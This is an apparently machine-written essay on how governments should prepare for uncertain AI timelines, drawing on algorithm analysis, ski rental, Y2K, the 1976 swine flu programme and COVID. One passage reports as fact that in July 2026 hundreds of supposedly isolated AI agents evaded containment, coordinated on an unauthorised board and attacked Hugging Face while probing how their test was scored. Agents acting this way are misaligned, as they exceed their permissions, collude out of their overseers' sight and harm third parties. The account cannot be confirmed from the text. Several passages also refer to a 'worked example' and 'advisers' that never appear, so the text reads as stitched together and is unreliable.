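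The simplex method is fast in practice. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report that the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and Roughgarden notes that the method routinely handles millions of variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Anyone who chose by worst case alone would have switched to the ellipsoid method, even though it has never been competitive in practice.

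Mathematicians also proved that the simplex method is fast on average for random problems. But real problems have a structure that random ones lack, so this only partly explained why the method is fast in practice. In *Distributional Analysis* (2020), Roughgarden treats such a result as an argument that good performance is plausible, even if nobody believes that real problems follow the assumed distribution.

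Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches in work that they first presented in 2001. An adversary may choose any problem, but a small amount of random noise then changes its numbers before the algorithm starts. If σ measures the size of the noise, the smoothed running time is:

S(n, σ) = the largest expected value of C(x + noise) over all x

Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's expected running time when an adversary chooses the worst input and random noise of size σ is then added to it. With no noise, this is the worst case, and with enough noise to drown out the adversary's choice, it becomes an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. A slight random change to a very slow problem will therefore probably produce one that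 the method solves quickly.

Their original bound was far too loose to predict running times. It grew with the 86th power of the number of constraints, so doubling the constraints multiplied it by about 8 × 10²⁵. Bach and Huiberts have since proved a much tighter bound on the number of steps, which grows less than sevenfold when the number of variables doubles.

Even so, smoothed analysis may not be the right explanation. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most real problems more than 99.9% of the entries are zero, whereas the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, Klee and Minty's problems can remain exponentially slow under one well-known rule for choosing the next corner. The theory also suggests that less precise data should make the method faster, but software makers advise users to enter data as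 precisely as they can.

Bach and colleagues instead studied textbooks, source code and user manuals, and interviewed developers. They then proved that the method takes polynomial time under assumptions based on how people write the software and prepare the data. This explanation seems stronger because anyone can check whether its assumptions hold.

The government could use the idea behind smoothed analysis to test its fast case. Officials could move each date by a few months or add a third company, and see whether the plan still fails. The weakness is serious if the plan fails in nearly every variation, but it probably doesn't deserve much money if the plan fails only when several dates coincide exactly. Officials shouldn't vary the theft this way, because the thief is an adversary who may deliberately choose the conditions that make the plan fail.

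### Hard problems and weak ciphers

People who use an algorithm want it to run fast even on its slowest input, while a cipher designer wants even the weakest key to be slow to break. A cipher based on a problem that is hard only in its worst instances can therefore be weak, because some of its keys may be easy to break.

The Merkle-Hellman cipher of 1978 had this weakness. It used the knapsack problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have resisted decades of work. Odlyzko writes in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that the best general method he knew of needed on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps for a list of 100 numbers.

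Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 6, 13, each number is larger than the sum of those before it. To make 21, the solver must use 13, because the others add up to only 11. That leaves 8, which requires 6, and then 2. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed disguising an easy list as a hard one:

1. The receiver multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. The list becomes 3, 20, 9, 4, which the receiver publishes.
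2. To send the message 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 16.
3. The receiver multiplies 16 by 11, which reverses the multiplication by 17, and gets 176. The remainder after dividing by 31 is 21.
4. The receiver solves the easy problem for 21 and recovers 1011.

An eavesdropper sees only the number 16 and a list with no obvious structure. The real system used about 100 much larger numbers and could be more than 100 times faster than RSA.

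In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the basic version. Lenstra explains in *Integer Programming and Cryptography* that Shamir did not solve the general knapsack problem, although *Scientific American* had reported that he did. The disguise left a pattern in the public numbers. Each was the denominator of some fraction close to the same secret ratio. Shamir used this pattern to find a multiplier that worked as well as the receiver's. His method failed for a few keys, but a cipher is useless once an attacker can break most of its keys. Other researchers soon broke versions that repeated the disguise several times.

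In 1996 Miklós Ajtai linked worst-case difficulty to the difficulty of breaking ordinary cryptographic keys. He worked with lattices, regular grids of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a short vector, or step, between two points of such a grid seems to be very hard. In *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems*, Ajtai (1998) describes how to generate random lattices. He proved that if a fast program can find a short vector in these lattices with probability at least one half, another fast program can approximately solve several standard problems in every lattice.

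If no fast program can handle every lattice, none can reliably handle random ones either. A designer can therefore pick keys at random without worrying that most will be weak. Regev's *Lattice-based Cryptography* contrasts this with ciphers based on factoring, whose designers know to avoid even numbers but may not know what else to avoid. The proof relies on random noise, as smoothed analysis does. With enough noise, every lattice looks almost uniform, so a program that succeeds on random lattices also helps with the hardest ones.

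Ajtai's result does not prove that any lattice problem is hard. Regev adds that researchers don't believe the approximate problems used in lattice ciphers are NP-hard. The extra assurance also required very large keys at first, since an early lattice cipher would have needed a public key of several gigabytes.

Emergency planners rarely have anything like Ajtai's theorem. If testers hired to break into one data centre fail, the government learns little about the security of the others. A successful drill on a random day shows that staff are ready for the worst day only if the two days are sufficiently alike, and they probably aren't.

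Planners who judge AI by its worst performance can also be looking at the wrong cases, because the worst case for a defender depends on what AI does best. *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that models are much better at some tasks than others, so by the time their weakest skills match those of humans, their strongest will be far ahead. A government that waits for AI to stop making silly mistakes will prepare too late, even if it thinks it is being cautious.

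### Renting or buying skis

Computer scientists use the ski-rental problem to study decisions made without knowing how long a need will last. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, but doesn't know the number of days, x, that the season will last. A skier who knew x in advance would pay the smaller of b and x.

The break-even rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If the season ends before day b, the skier has paid x, which is the lowest possible cost. Otherwise the skier has paid (b − 1) + b = 2b − 1, while buying at once would have cost b. The ratio is:

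(2b − 1) ÷ b = 2 − 1/b

If skis cost 10, the skier pays at most 19, compared with 10 for a skier with full knowledge of the future. The largest possible ratio between these two costs, here 1.9, is called the rule's competitive ratio.

No other fixed rule has a better ratio. Suppose a skier plans to buy on day t and the season ends that day, so the skier pays t − 1 + b. If t is no later than b, the lowest possible cost was t, and the ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/t, which is smallest when t = b. If t is later than b, the ratio is at least 2. A skier who never buys may have to rent indefinitely, so the ratio can grow without limit.

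The skier can get a better guarantee by choosing the buying day at random. With a suitable distribution, the expected cost is at most about 1.58 times the best possible cost, provided that the season's length doesn't depend on the random choice.

### Adding a forecast

Skiers usually have some idea of how long the season will last. The obvious way to use such a forecast is to buy skis at once if it predicts at least b days, and otherwise to rent all season. This costs as little as possible when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is nine days and the season lasts 200, a skier who could have bought skis for 10 pays 200 in rent.

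Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a revised version of a 2018 conference paper, found a way to use the forecast while limiting the damage if it is wrong. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, with a smaller number expressing more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb. If it is shorter, the skier rents until day b/λ and then buys. (Both days are rounded up.)

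Suppose the forecast is long and correct. The skier pays less than λb in rent and then b for the skis, so the total is at most 1 + λ times the best possible cost. If the forecast is long but the season ends on day λb, just after the purchase, the skier has paid almost b + λb when renting would have cost λb. The ratio is then at most:

(b + λb) ÷ λb = 1 + 1/λ

If a short forecast is correct, the skier only rents and loses nothing. If it is wrong, the skier pays at most b/λ in rent plus b for the skis, whereas buying at once would have cost b, so the limit is again 1 + 1/λ.

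The table shows the guarantees, with the exact worst ratios for b = 10 in brackets.

| λ | Buying day after a long forecast | Buying day after a short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1.1 (1.0) | 11 (10.9) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.5 (1.4) | 3 (2.9) |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 (1.9) | 2 (1.9) |

At λ = 1 the skier ignores the forecast and follows the break-even rule. At λ = 0.5 the skier does better if the forecast is right, but risks paying nearly three times the best possible cost if it is wrong.

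No fixed rule can avoid this trade-off. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that when b is large, any rule without randomness that guarantees a ratio of 1 + λ when the forecast is correct must allow a ratio of at least about 1 + 1/λ when it is wrong. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier has to buy by about day λb to meet the guarantee, and the season may end that day.

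Randomised rules have a better trade-off. If γ is the worst expected ratio the skier will accept, no randomised rule can guarantee an expected ratio below γ × ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)) when the forecast is right. For γ = 3 this limit is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a fixed rule.

### From skis to AI safeguards

Suppose the government can protect an important data centre by hiring a firm for 1 unit a year or by building lasting protection for 10 units. Assume for now that both work equally well, and that the need for either ends when transformative AI arrives, because the government will then require different safeguards. The season is the number of years until arrival, and an AI timeline is a forecast of that number.

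A best-estimate planner who expects a long wait trusts the forecast completely and builds at once. A planner who wants the best guarantee without a forecast hires the firm for nine years and builds at the start of the tenth. A government that uses λ = 0.5 falls between these two planners.

Counting from the start of 2027, Ord's median of 2038 gives 12 years and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 gives four, although they are forecasting somewhat different events. With λ = 0.5, a government that relies on Ord's forecast builds at the start of 2031. If AI arrives in 2038, the government pays 14 units instead of the minimum of 10. If AI arrives at the end of 2030, the government pays only 4, the minimum, because it has not yet started building. If it had trusted Ord's forecast completely and built at once, it would have paid 10 in either case.

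The rule depends only on whether the forecast is shorter or longer than ten years. If Ord changed his median from 2038 to 2060, the government's plan would stay the same. Forecasters can disagree widely about the date without affecting this decision, as long as they agree on which side of the break-even point it falls.

A planner with credible probabilities can often do better on average. The advisers gave a one-in-five chance of arrival in two years and a four-in-five chance of arrival in twenty. With those odds, building at once costs 10 units, while the break-even rule has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 19 = 15.6. The break-even rule therefore costs 5.6 units more on average, but its guarantee holds even if the advisers are badly wrong.

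Ski rental is a poor model of AI planning in other ways, above all because the skier can lose only money. A government can recover from paying three times too much for security, but perhaps not from losing control of a dangerous AI system. Rented skis are also as good as bought ones, whereas a hired firm may fail to stop a theft that a purpose-built site would have prevented.

A ratio can also hide large losses. In the worked example, waiting loses 100 units under fast progress and the fast-case plan loses 50, a ratio of 2. With the 900 units of unavoidable damage added earlier, the ratio falls to 1,000 ÷ 950, or about 1.05. Waiting then looks almost as good as the best plan, although it still loses 50 units more. Under slow progress, the ratio exaggerates small losses, because waiting loses nothing and any preparation therefore has an infinite ratio.

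The skier also gets one forecast at the beginning, while the government will see new evidence every few months and can revise its plans. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how to adjust λ and improve the forecasts over many seasons. But that requires a series of similar decisions, and transformative AI will arrive only once. A government can learn from smaller decisions, such as how long to allow for securing each data centre, but it has no past arrivals from which to judge how far to trust Ord or Kokotajlo.

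Buying skis doesn't change how long the ski season lasts, but a government's preparations may change when AI arrives. Building secure data centres and letting companies train models in them may speed up progress, while restricting training may slow it down. The competitive ratio compares two ways of acting in a season of the same length, so it can't show whether it is good to change that length.

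## Estimating the costs of preparing too little and too much

The losses in the worked example were illustrative. A real government would have to estimate its own, and a wrong estimate can change the choice of plan as much as a wrong forecast can. Officials are likely to estimate visible losses, such as a wrecked hospital network, much better than losses that are hard to see, such as a medical discovery that nobody made.

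### What each mistake costs

| Mistake | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing too little | Direct harm | Criminals use a stolen AI system to shut down hospitals' computers |
| Preparing too little | Irreversible loss | A company publishes a dangerous model that nobody can recall |
| Preparing too little | Rushed measures | Ministers disconnect whole networks because nobody has listed the vulnerable systems |
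| Preparing too much | Money and talent | Engineers who could have improved schools or hospitals spend years on an emergency programme |
| Preparing too much | Delayed benefits | Patients wait two more years for a useful diagnostic tool |
| Preparing too much | Rules fitted to the wrong technology | Regulators license giant data centres, and the danger comes from small, efficient models |
| Preparing too much | Lost credibility | The named year passes quietly, and voters ignore the next warning |
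| Preparing too much | Racing | A rival takes the programme as evidence that AI is close and speeds up |

Irreversible losses are easy to underestimate. Suppose an attack causes 2 units of damage a year. If engineers repair the damage after five years, the total is 10. If the damage is permanent and the government discounts future losses by 3% a year, the total is 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67. An official who counts only the first year's damage would record 2 in both cases. Preparing too much can also do lasting harm, for example if emergency powers stay in force long after the emergency.

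A policy that is sensible if transformative AI arrives early may be harmful if it arrives late. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of American limits on chip exports to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the limits may have kept China behind at the crucial time. By 2035, however, they may have backfired, because Chinese companies will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build their own chip industry. Ord says the White House considered this danger but was thinking about shorter timelines.

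The effects of racing are hard to estimate because forecasts can affect the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Gordon Moore thought the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every chip company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. An emergency programme could similarly push rival states to keep up, and would then make fast progress more likely as well as less damaging.

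Leaving out the less visible costs can change the decision. In the worked example, the emergency programme loses 30 units under middling or slow progress. Suppose 12 of those come from lost credibility and unsuitable rules, which matter only if the emergency doesn't come. Officials who count only salaries and buildings would enter 18. If progress isn't fast, the programme would then seem to cost about 9.1 units more than the middle plan on average, instead of 21.1. The chance of fast progress at which the government should switch to the emergency programme would fall from 51% to:

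9.1 ÷ (9.1 + 20) ≈ 31%

### Is it cheaper to prepare too much?

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments will have visibly failed. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has only paid early for technical staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI systems, all of which are useful anyway.

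Preparing too much diverts money from present dangers to speculative ones. Large companies can afford to comply with premature rules more easily than start-ups can. Restrictions on open models might leave power with a few laboratories, and limits on current AI tools could hamper people who use them for defence. Nobody can count the research that such rules discourage. The RAND researchers also warn that people can use the argument for worst-case planning to justify almost any safety spending, since they can always point to some possible catastrophe.

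The argument for preparing early compares a disastrous failure with a cheap and useful precaution. That comparison is fair for a small team that tests AI systems, but poor for an emergency programme that takes over much of a government's technical workforce, because little of that spending would be useful if AI progressed slowly. Whether it is worse to prepare too little or too much therefore depends on the measure, and the government has to assess each one separately.

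Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach. They separate investments that are useful on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on some. They also match different policies to different kinds of evidence, but they don't rank individual measures.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing, monitoring, international forums | Now | Useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 |
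| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | Results take years, and stopping and starting is expensive |
| Security against dangerous capabilities | When a capability exists, planning for the shorter plausible timelines | A model that helps design pathogens is dangerous before anyone sells it |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs or wages change, using systems built beforehand | The effects are visible, but new benefit systems take years to set up |
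| Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Only if early arrival seems likely enough | They make sense only on short timelines |

For security, the researchers judge that being caught unprepared is substantially worse than building testing capacity too early, but they give no figures. They also disclose that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised the work. This matters less for their discussion of costs than it would for measurements, because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

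### The year-2000 repairs

Past scares provide some of the missing figures. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies, especially in English-speaking countries, checked and rewrote enormous amounts of code to prevent failures.

Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K fixes cost. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, estimated that the world spent $200 billion and attributed half of that to the United States (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 1999). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) also cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion.

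Very little went wrong at Y2K. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite worked less well for a time. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary because the risks of inaction had looked "too dire to justify a lesser effort". Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* criticizes the committee's report for avoiding any deep inquiry into whether the money was well spent.

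The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger of Y2K in print since 1998. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that the repairs prevented some minor problems but most of the money was wasted. He thinks nearly everyone should have repaired only a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Italy came close to doing this, as its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and worked only on critical systems. Some British advisers told travellers to avoid Italy, but it had no serious trouble.

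The senators gave several reasons why unprepared countries fared well. Late starters could use American tools and experience, many organisations set their clocks back, and others put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. Some failures also went unreported. The committee's chairman says in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

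Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done so too. That is a good criticism of Australia's spending, which officials put at A$12 billion, but not every country could have relied on others, because someone had to write the tools and discover which systems were at risk.

Quiggin also argues from what people knew at the time. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as companies began to process dates in the following year, and 65% on or after 1 January 2000. No critical system failed in 1999. Quiggin infers that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This goes a little too far, because many organisations had already repaired their systems by then, and the systems that failed early may not have been typical. But the lack of critical failures in 1999 was a good reason to doubt the worst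 predictions. Tests of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines) were another. In late 1998 analysts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. A year later they expected 0.001% to fail, at least 2,000 times fewer.

Even some critics thought most of the money was well spent. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research firm IDC blamed exaggeration for $70 billion of the cost, about 22% of the $320 billion it estimated was spent worldwide. New Zealand's Y2K commissioner rejected that claim because IDC had based it on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

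This is fairly good evidence that checking every minor system was wasteful, but weak evidence against repairing critical systems, since Italy repaired those too. The repairs also had some lasting value, because organisations replaced old equipment they would have had to replace eventually, and many discovered they had no accurate list of their computer systems.

### Why successful preparation looks like waste

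People can see only what happened under the plan a government chose. If good preparation prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger.

Suppose an observer in 1999 thinks there is a 50% chance that the Y2K problem is serious. If it is serious, thorough repairs have a 90% chance of preventing trouble. If it isn't, there will be no trouble anyway. When nothing goes wrong in a country that made the repairs, the chance that the danger was serious becomes:

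(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If a country prepared thoroughly for the Y2K bug and nothing went wrong, an observer learns almost nothing about whether the threat was real. But suppose the observer also looks at a country that did nothing, starting from a 50% chance that the threat was real. If it was real, that country had only a 10% chance of avoiding a serious problem. If it wasn't, the country was certain to avoid one. When nothing goes wrong there, the chance that the threat was real falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Italy matters so much to the argument because it came close to this case, but it did some repairs, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

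Voters rarely compare the costs of preparing too little and too much. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. On this evidence, elected governments will tend to prepare too little.

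But the incentives can also favour preparing too much. Quiggin points out that a manager who waited for failures would have received little credit for saving money, and if anything had broken, a lawsuit would almost certainly have succeeded. Nobody sued managers for spending too much. He thinks this is partly why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are more common, spent so freely. Whether a government prepares too much or too little may therefore depend on whom people will blame.

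### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In February 1976 more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended offering a vaccine to the whole population. The argument in the supporting memo was that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks.

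No pandemic came, and *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* notes that researchers never isolated the virus outside Fort Dix. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one additional case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be roughly 450 people. Officials halted the programme in December, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

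Most Americans never got the vaccine, and the virus didn't spread among them either, so this preparation can't have looked unnecessary only because it worked.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, a chapter of their study for the health secretary, explain how the decision went wrong. One expert described the choice to them as a table with four cells, depending on whether the government vaccinated and whether a pandemic came. He saw avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. But if an unneeded programme has no drawbacks, even a tiny chance of a pandemic justifies it, so nobody has to ask how large the chance is. Sencer was proud of refusing to put a number on that chance. The study found that almost everyone he consulted thought a pandemic less likely than not, but that concern about the worst case kept him from planning for the more likely one.

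The money spent on the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme mattered less than either the cases of paralysis or the damage to public trust, which made some people less willing to be vaccinated afterwards. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision they helped make, partly by arguing that the programme would have cost less than $500 million in 2006 prices, compared with the "astronomical" cost of a pandemic. This argument is persuasive if only money counts. At a 1% chance of a pandemic, a $137 million programme would pay for itself if it could prevent $13.7 billion of losses, but this calculation leaves out the paralysis and the lost trust.

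The government could have avoided much of this cost by treating manufacture and vaccination as separate decisions. It had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because companies grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that it had no such deadline for injecting anyone. The virologist Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, recalls insisting on immediate vaccination instead of a stockpile. He had a reason to worry about speed, because the programme vaccinated about 4.5 million people a week and at that rate would have needed 44 weeks to reach 200 million. Sceptical state officials claimed they could have done it in two months if the virus had reappeared, which seems optimistic.

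### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Until 1976, American officials mostly waited for a new virus to be detected before planning for a pandemic, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. By 2019 many governments had standing plans, and experts had begun to grade them. The Global Health Security Index, published that October, ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness and Britain second. Both then had very high death rates from COVID-19. Early studies found that countries with high scores had done no better than others. Later research that adjusted for older populations and uncounted deaths found some benefit, although the United States remained an exception.

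Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its main plan was for influenza, and officials had thought little about how to stop a new disease from spreading, as opposed to how to cope with the deaths. They had to improvise a national lockdown, one of the bluntest measures available.

South Korea had prepared for something closer to what happened. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, infected 186 people there in 2015, the government made it possible to approve new tests in an emergency. It approved a COVID-19 test in early February 2020, about two weeks after its first case, and never imposed a national lockdown that year. About 900 South Koreans had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, compared with more than 70,000 people in Britain. Tests weren't the only reason for the difference, since South Korea also had strong powers to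 trace contacts and a public used to wearing masks.

COVID-19 also shows how a stockpile can shrink when it seems unnecessary. American officials released about 85 million high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared, and didn't replace most of them. In early 2020 the national stockpile had about 12 million, though a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

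In 2016 an expert commission recommended spending an additional $4.5 billion a year worldwide on preparing for pandemics. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024. If the extra spending had reduced that loss by only 1%, it would have saved $138 billion, enough to pay for the programme for about 30 years. Britain's experience gives reason to doubt that spending would achieve even a 1% reduction if the money went on the wrong plan. This is a reason for AI planners to favour abilities that are useful in many emergencies, such as quickly testing an unfamiliar system, over detailed plans for one kind of AI.

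### Two cases from AI

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 is the usual example of excessive caution about AI. In February 2019 the company published a small version of the model but withheld the largest one, because it feared people would use the largest one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check its claims without the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

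The delay had a limited effect, because by August two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, since no wave of harm followed when the full model became available to anyone in November. The quiet months before then are weaker evidence, because withholding the model may have prevented misuse.

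OpenAI's caution also did little harm. It delayed the full model by nine months, and researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime. The damage to the company's credibility may have been greater, because people still bring up GPT-2 when a developer calls a new model too dangerous to release. But a false alarm about a weak model in 2019 is weak evidence about whether a later warning is false.

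The opposite mistake, preparing too little, had more obvious consequences in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into computers. From 11 to 13 July, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

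OpenAI had isolated the agents, so it had foreseen at least part of the danger, but the isolation failed both between the agents and between the test and the outside world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It later stopped some of its training for two weeks, a much less targeted measure than containing one test.

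This incident shows that a developer can need strong containment before its model goes on sale. Better isolation and closer monitoring would have been worth having however quickly AI progresses, and they cost far less than most items in the government's emergency plan. The incident doesn't show that AI will progress quickly, and it isn't evidence for or against the value of a national emergency programme.

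### When preparation makes things worse

So far, unneeded preparations have at worst wasted resources or harmed people by accident. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make society less safe if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

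"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. On this view, AI's effects may be enormous but will take decades to arrive, because companies have to build useful products and organisations have to change how they work. Change will be especially slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. The main harms will be familiar ones, including accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power, and society will have time to respond to them.

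They mainly criticise nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, limits on open models and similar controls. If only a few companies may build advanced models, many services will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Fewer independent researchers will be able to look for flaws. As the cost of training falls, governments will also need increasingly intrusive controls to stop others from building such models.

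Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting models would prevent much misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email usually can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud, so other defences, such as the recipient's spam filter, often work better. They recommend resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They want governments to collect better evidence, for example through incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

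If they are right, the worked example understates the harm the emergency programme would do. If the programme's controls add 10 units of harm under either middling or slow progress, it loses 40 units in each case instead of 30. It then loses about 31.1 units more than the middle plan on average when progress isn't fast, and the chance of fast progress has to exceed about 61%, instead of 51%, to justify it.

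Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that AI will spread slowly. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, argues that people have adopted language models unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers' permission. Slow adoption also wouldn't prevent every harm, since Hugging Face's customers were at risk from OpenAI's agents whether or not they had bought them.

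Resilience also takes time to build. Hospitals, for example, can't replace all their old computers in six months. Resilience is also little help against a loss that nobody can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a loss unlikely because they expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means, such as auditing and limits on what a system may do. Their policy advice therefore depends heavily on their forecast. They acknowledge that measures against one set of dangers may worsen the other.

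The practical disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* forecasters agreed in a joint essay in late 2025 that AI would not be a normal technology if systems able to do nearly everything people can do arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and government expertise are valuable. Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same measures, and cite Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a dangerous capability matters less if practical barriers make it hard to use. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) supports resilience even for a country that wants to win a race, because accidents and misuse reduce what it gains from AI.

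Planning for the worst case and planning for the best estimate still conflict over nonproliferation, which means restricting who may build advanced models. These restrictions could prevent a catastrophe if progress is fast but do real damage if it is slow, so the government can't adopt them simply to be safe. It can secure its own data centres and train people to test AI systems without first deciding whether to impose the restrictions.

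## How much preparation a small chance of catastrophe justifies

A government can estimate what it would cost to lose a hospital network. The cost of losing civilisation is much harder to estimate, and it can decide the whole calculation. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of causing 10 units of damage, a 10% chance of causing 100, and a 0.1% chance of causing 100,000. The expected loss is:

0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 5 + 10 + 100 = 115

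The least likely outcome contributes 87% of the total. If one adviser puts its probability at 0.1% and another at 0.2%, the second will report almost twice the expected loss, and nobody can tell from the record of past catastrophes which of them is right.

### An expected loss without limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found conditions under which the worst outcomes dominate completely, a result he called the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used the climate as his main example, but the argument applies to other dangers whose possible size is uncertain. It has four steps:

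1. A loss hurts more if people are already poor. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^θ to someone who consumes c, where θ measures aversion to risk. If θ is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra pound is worth 100 times as much as it is now.
2. Suppose planners knew how widely future outcomes vary, and the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve. Severe disasters would then be so rare that the expected value of an extra pound would be finite.
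3. Planners don't know how widely outcomes vary. They have to estimate it from limited data, so they average over many bell curves, including some very wide ones. The result has a fat tail, which means that the probability of ever worse disasters falls slowly. More data makes the tail thinner but never removes it.
4. Far out in the tail, the value of an extra pound rises faster than the probability falls, so its expected value has no limit.

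A simplified example with θ = 2 shows how a thin tail differs from a fat one. Each contribution is a probability multiplied by the value of an extra pound.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra pound | Thin-tail probability | Contribution | Fat-tail probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
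| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The thin-tail total stays just above 11 however many rows the planner adds, while the fat-tail total grows about tenfold with each row. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today so that survivors of the worst case have slightly more.

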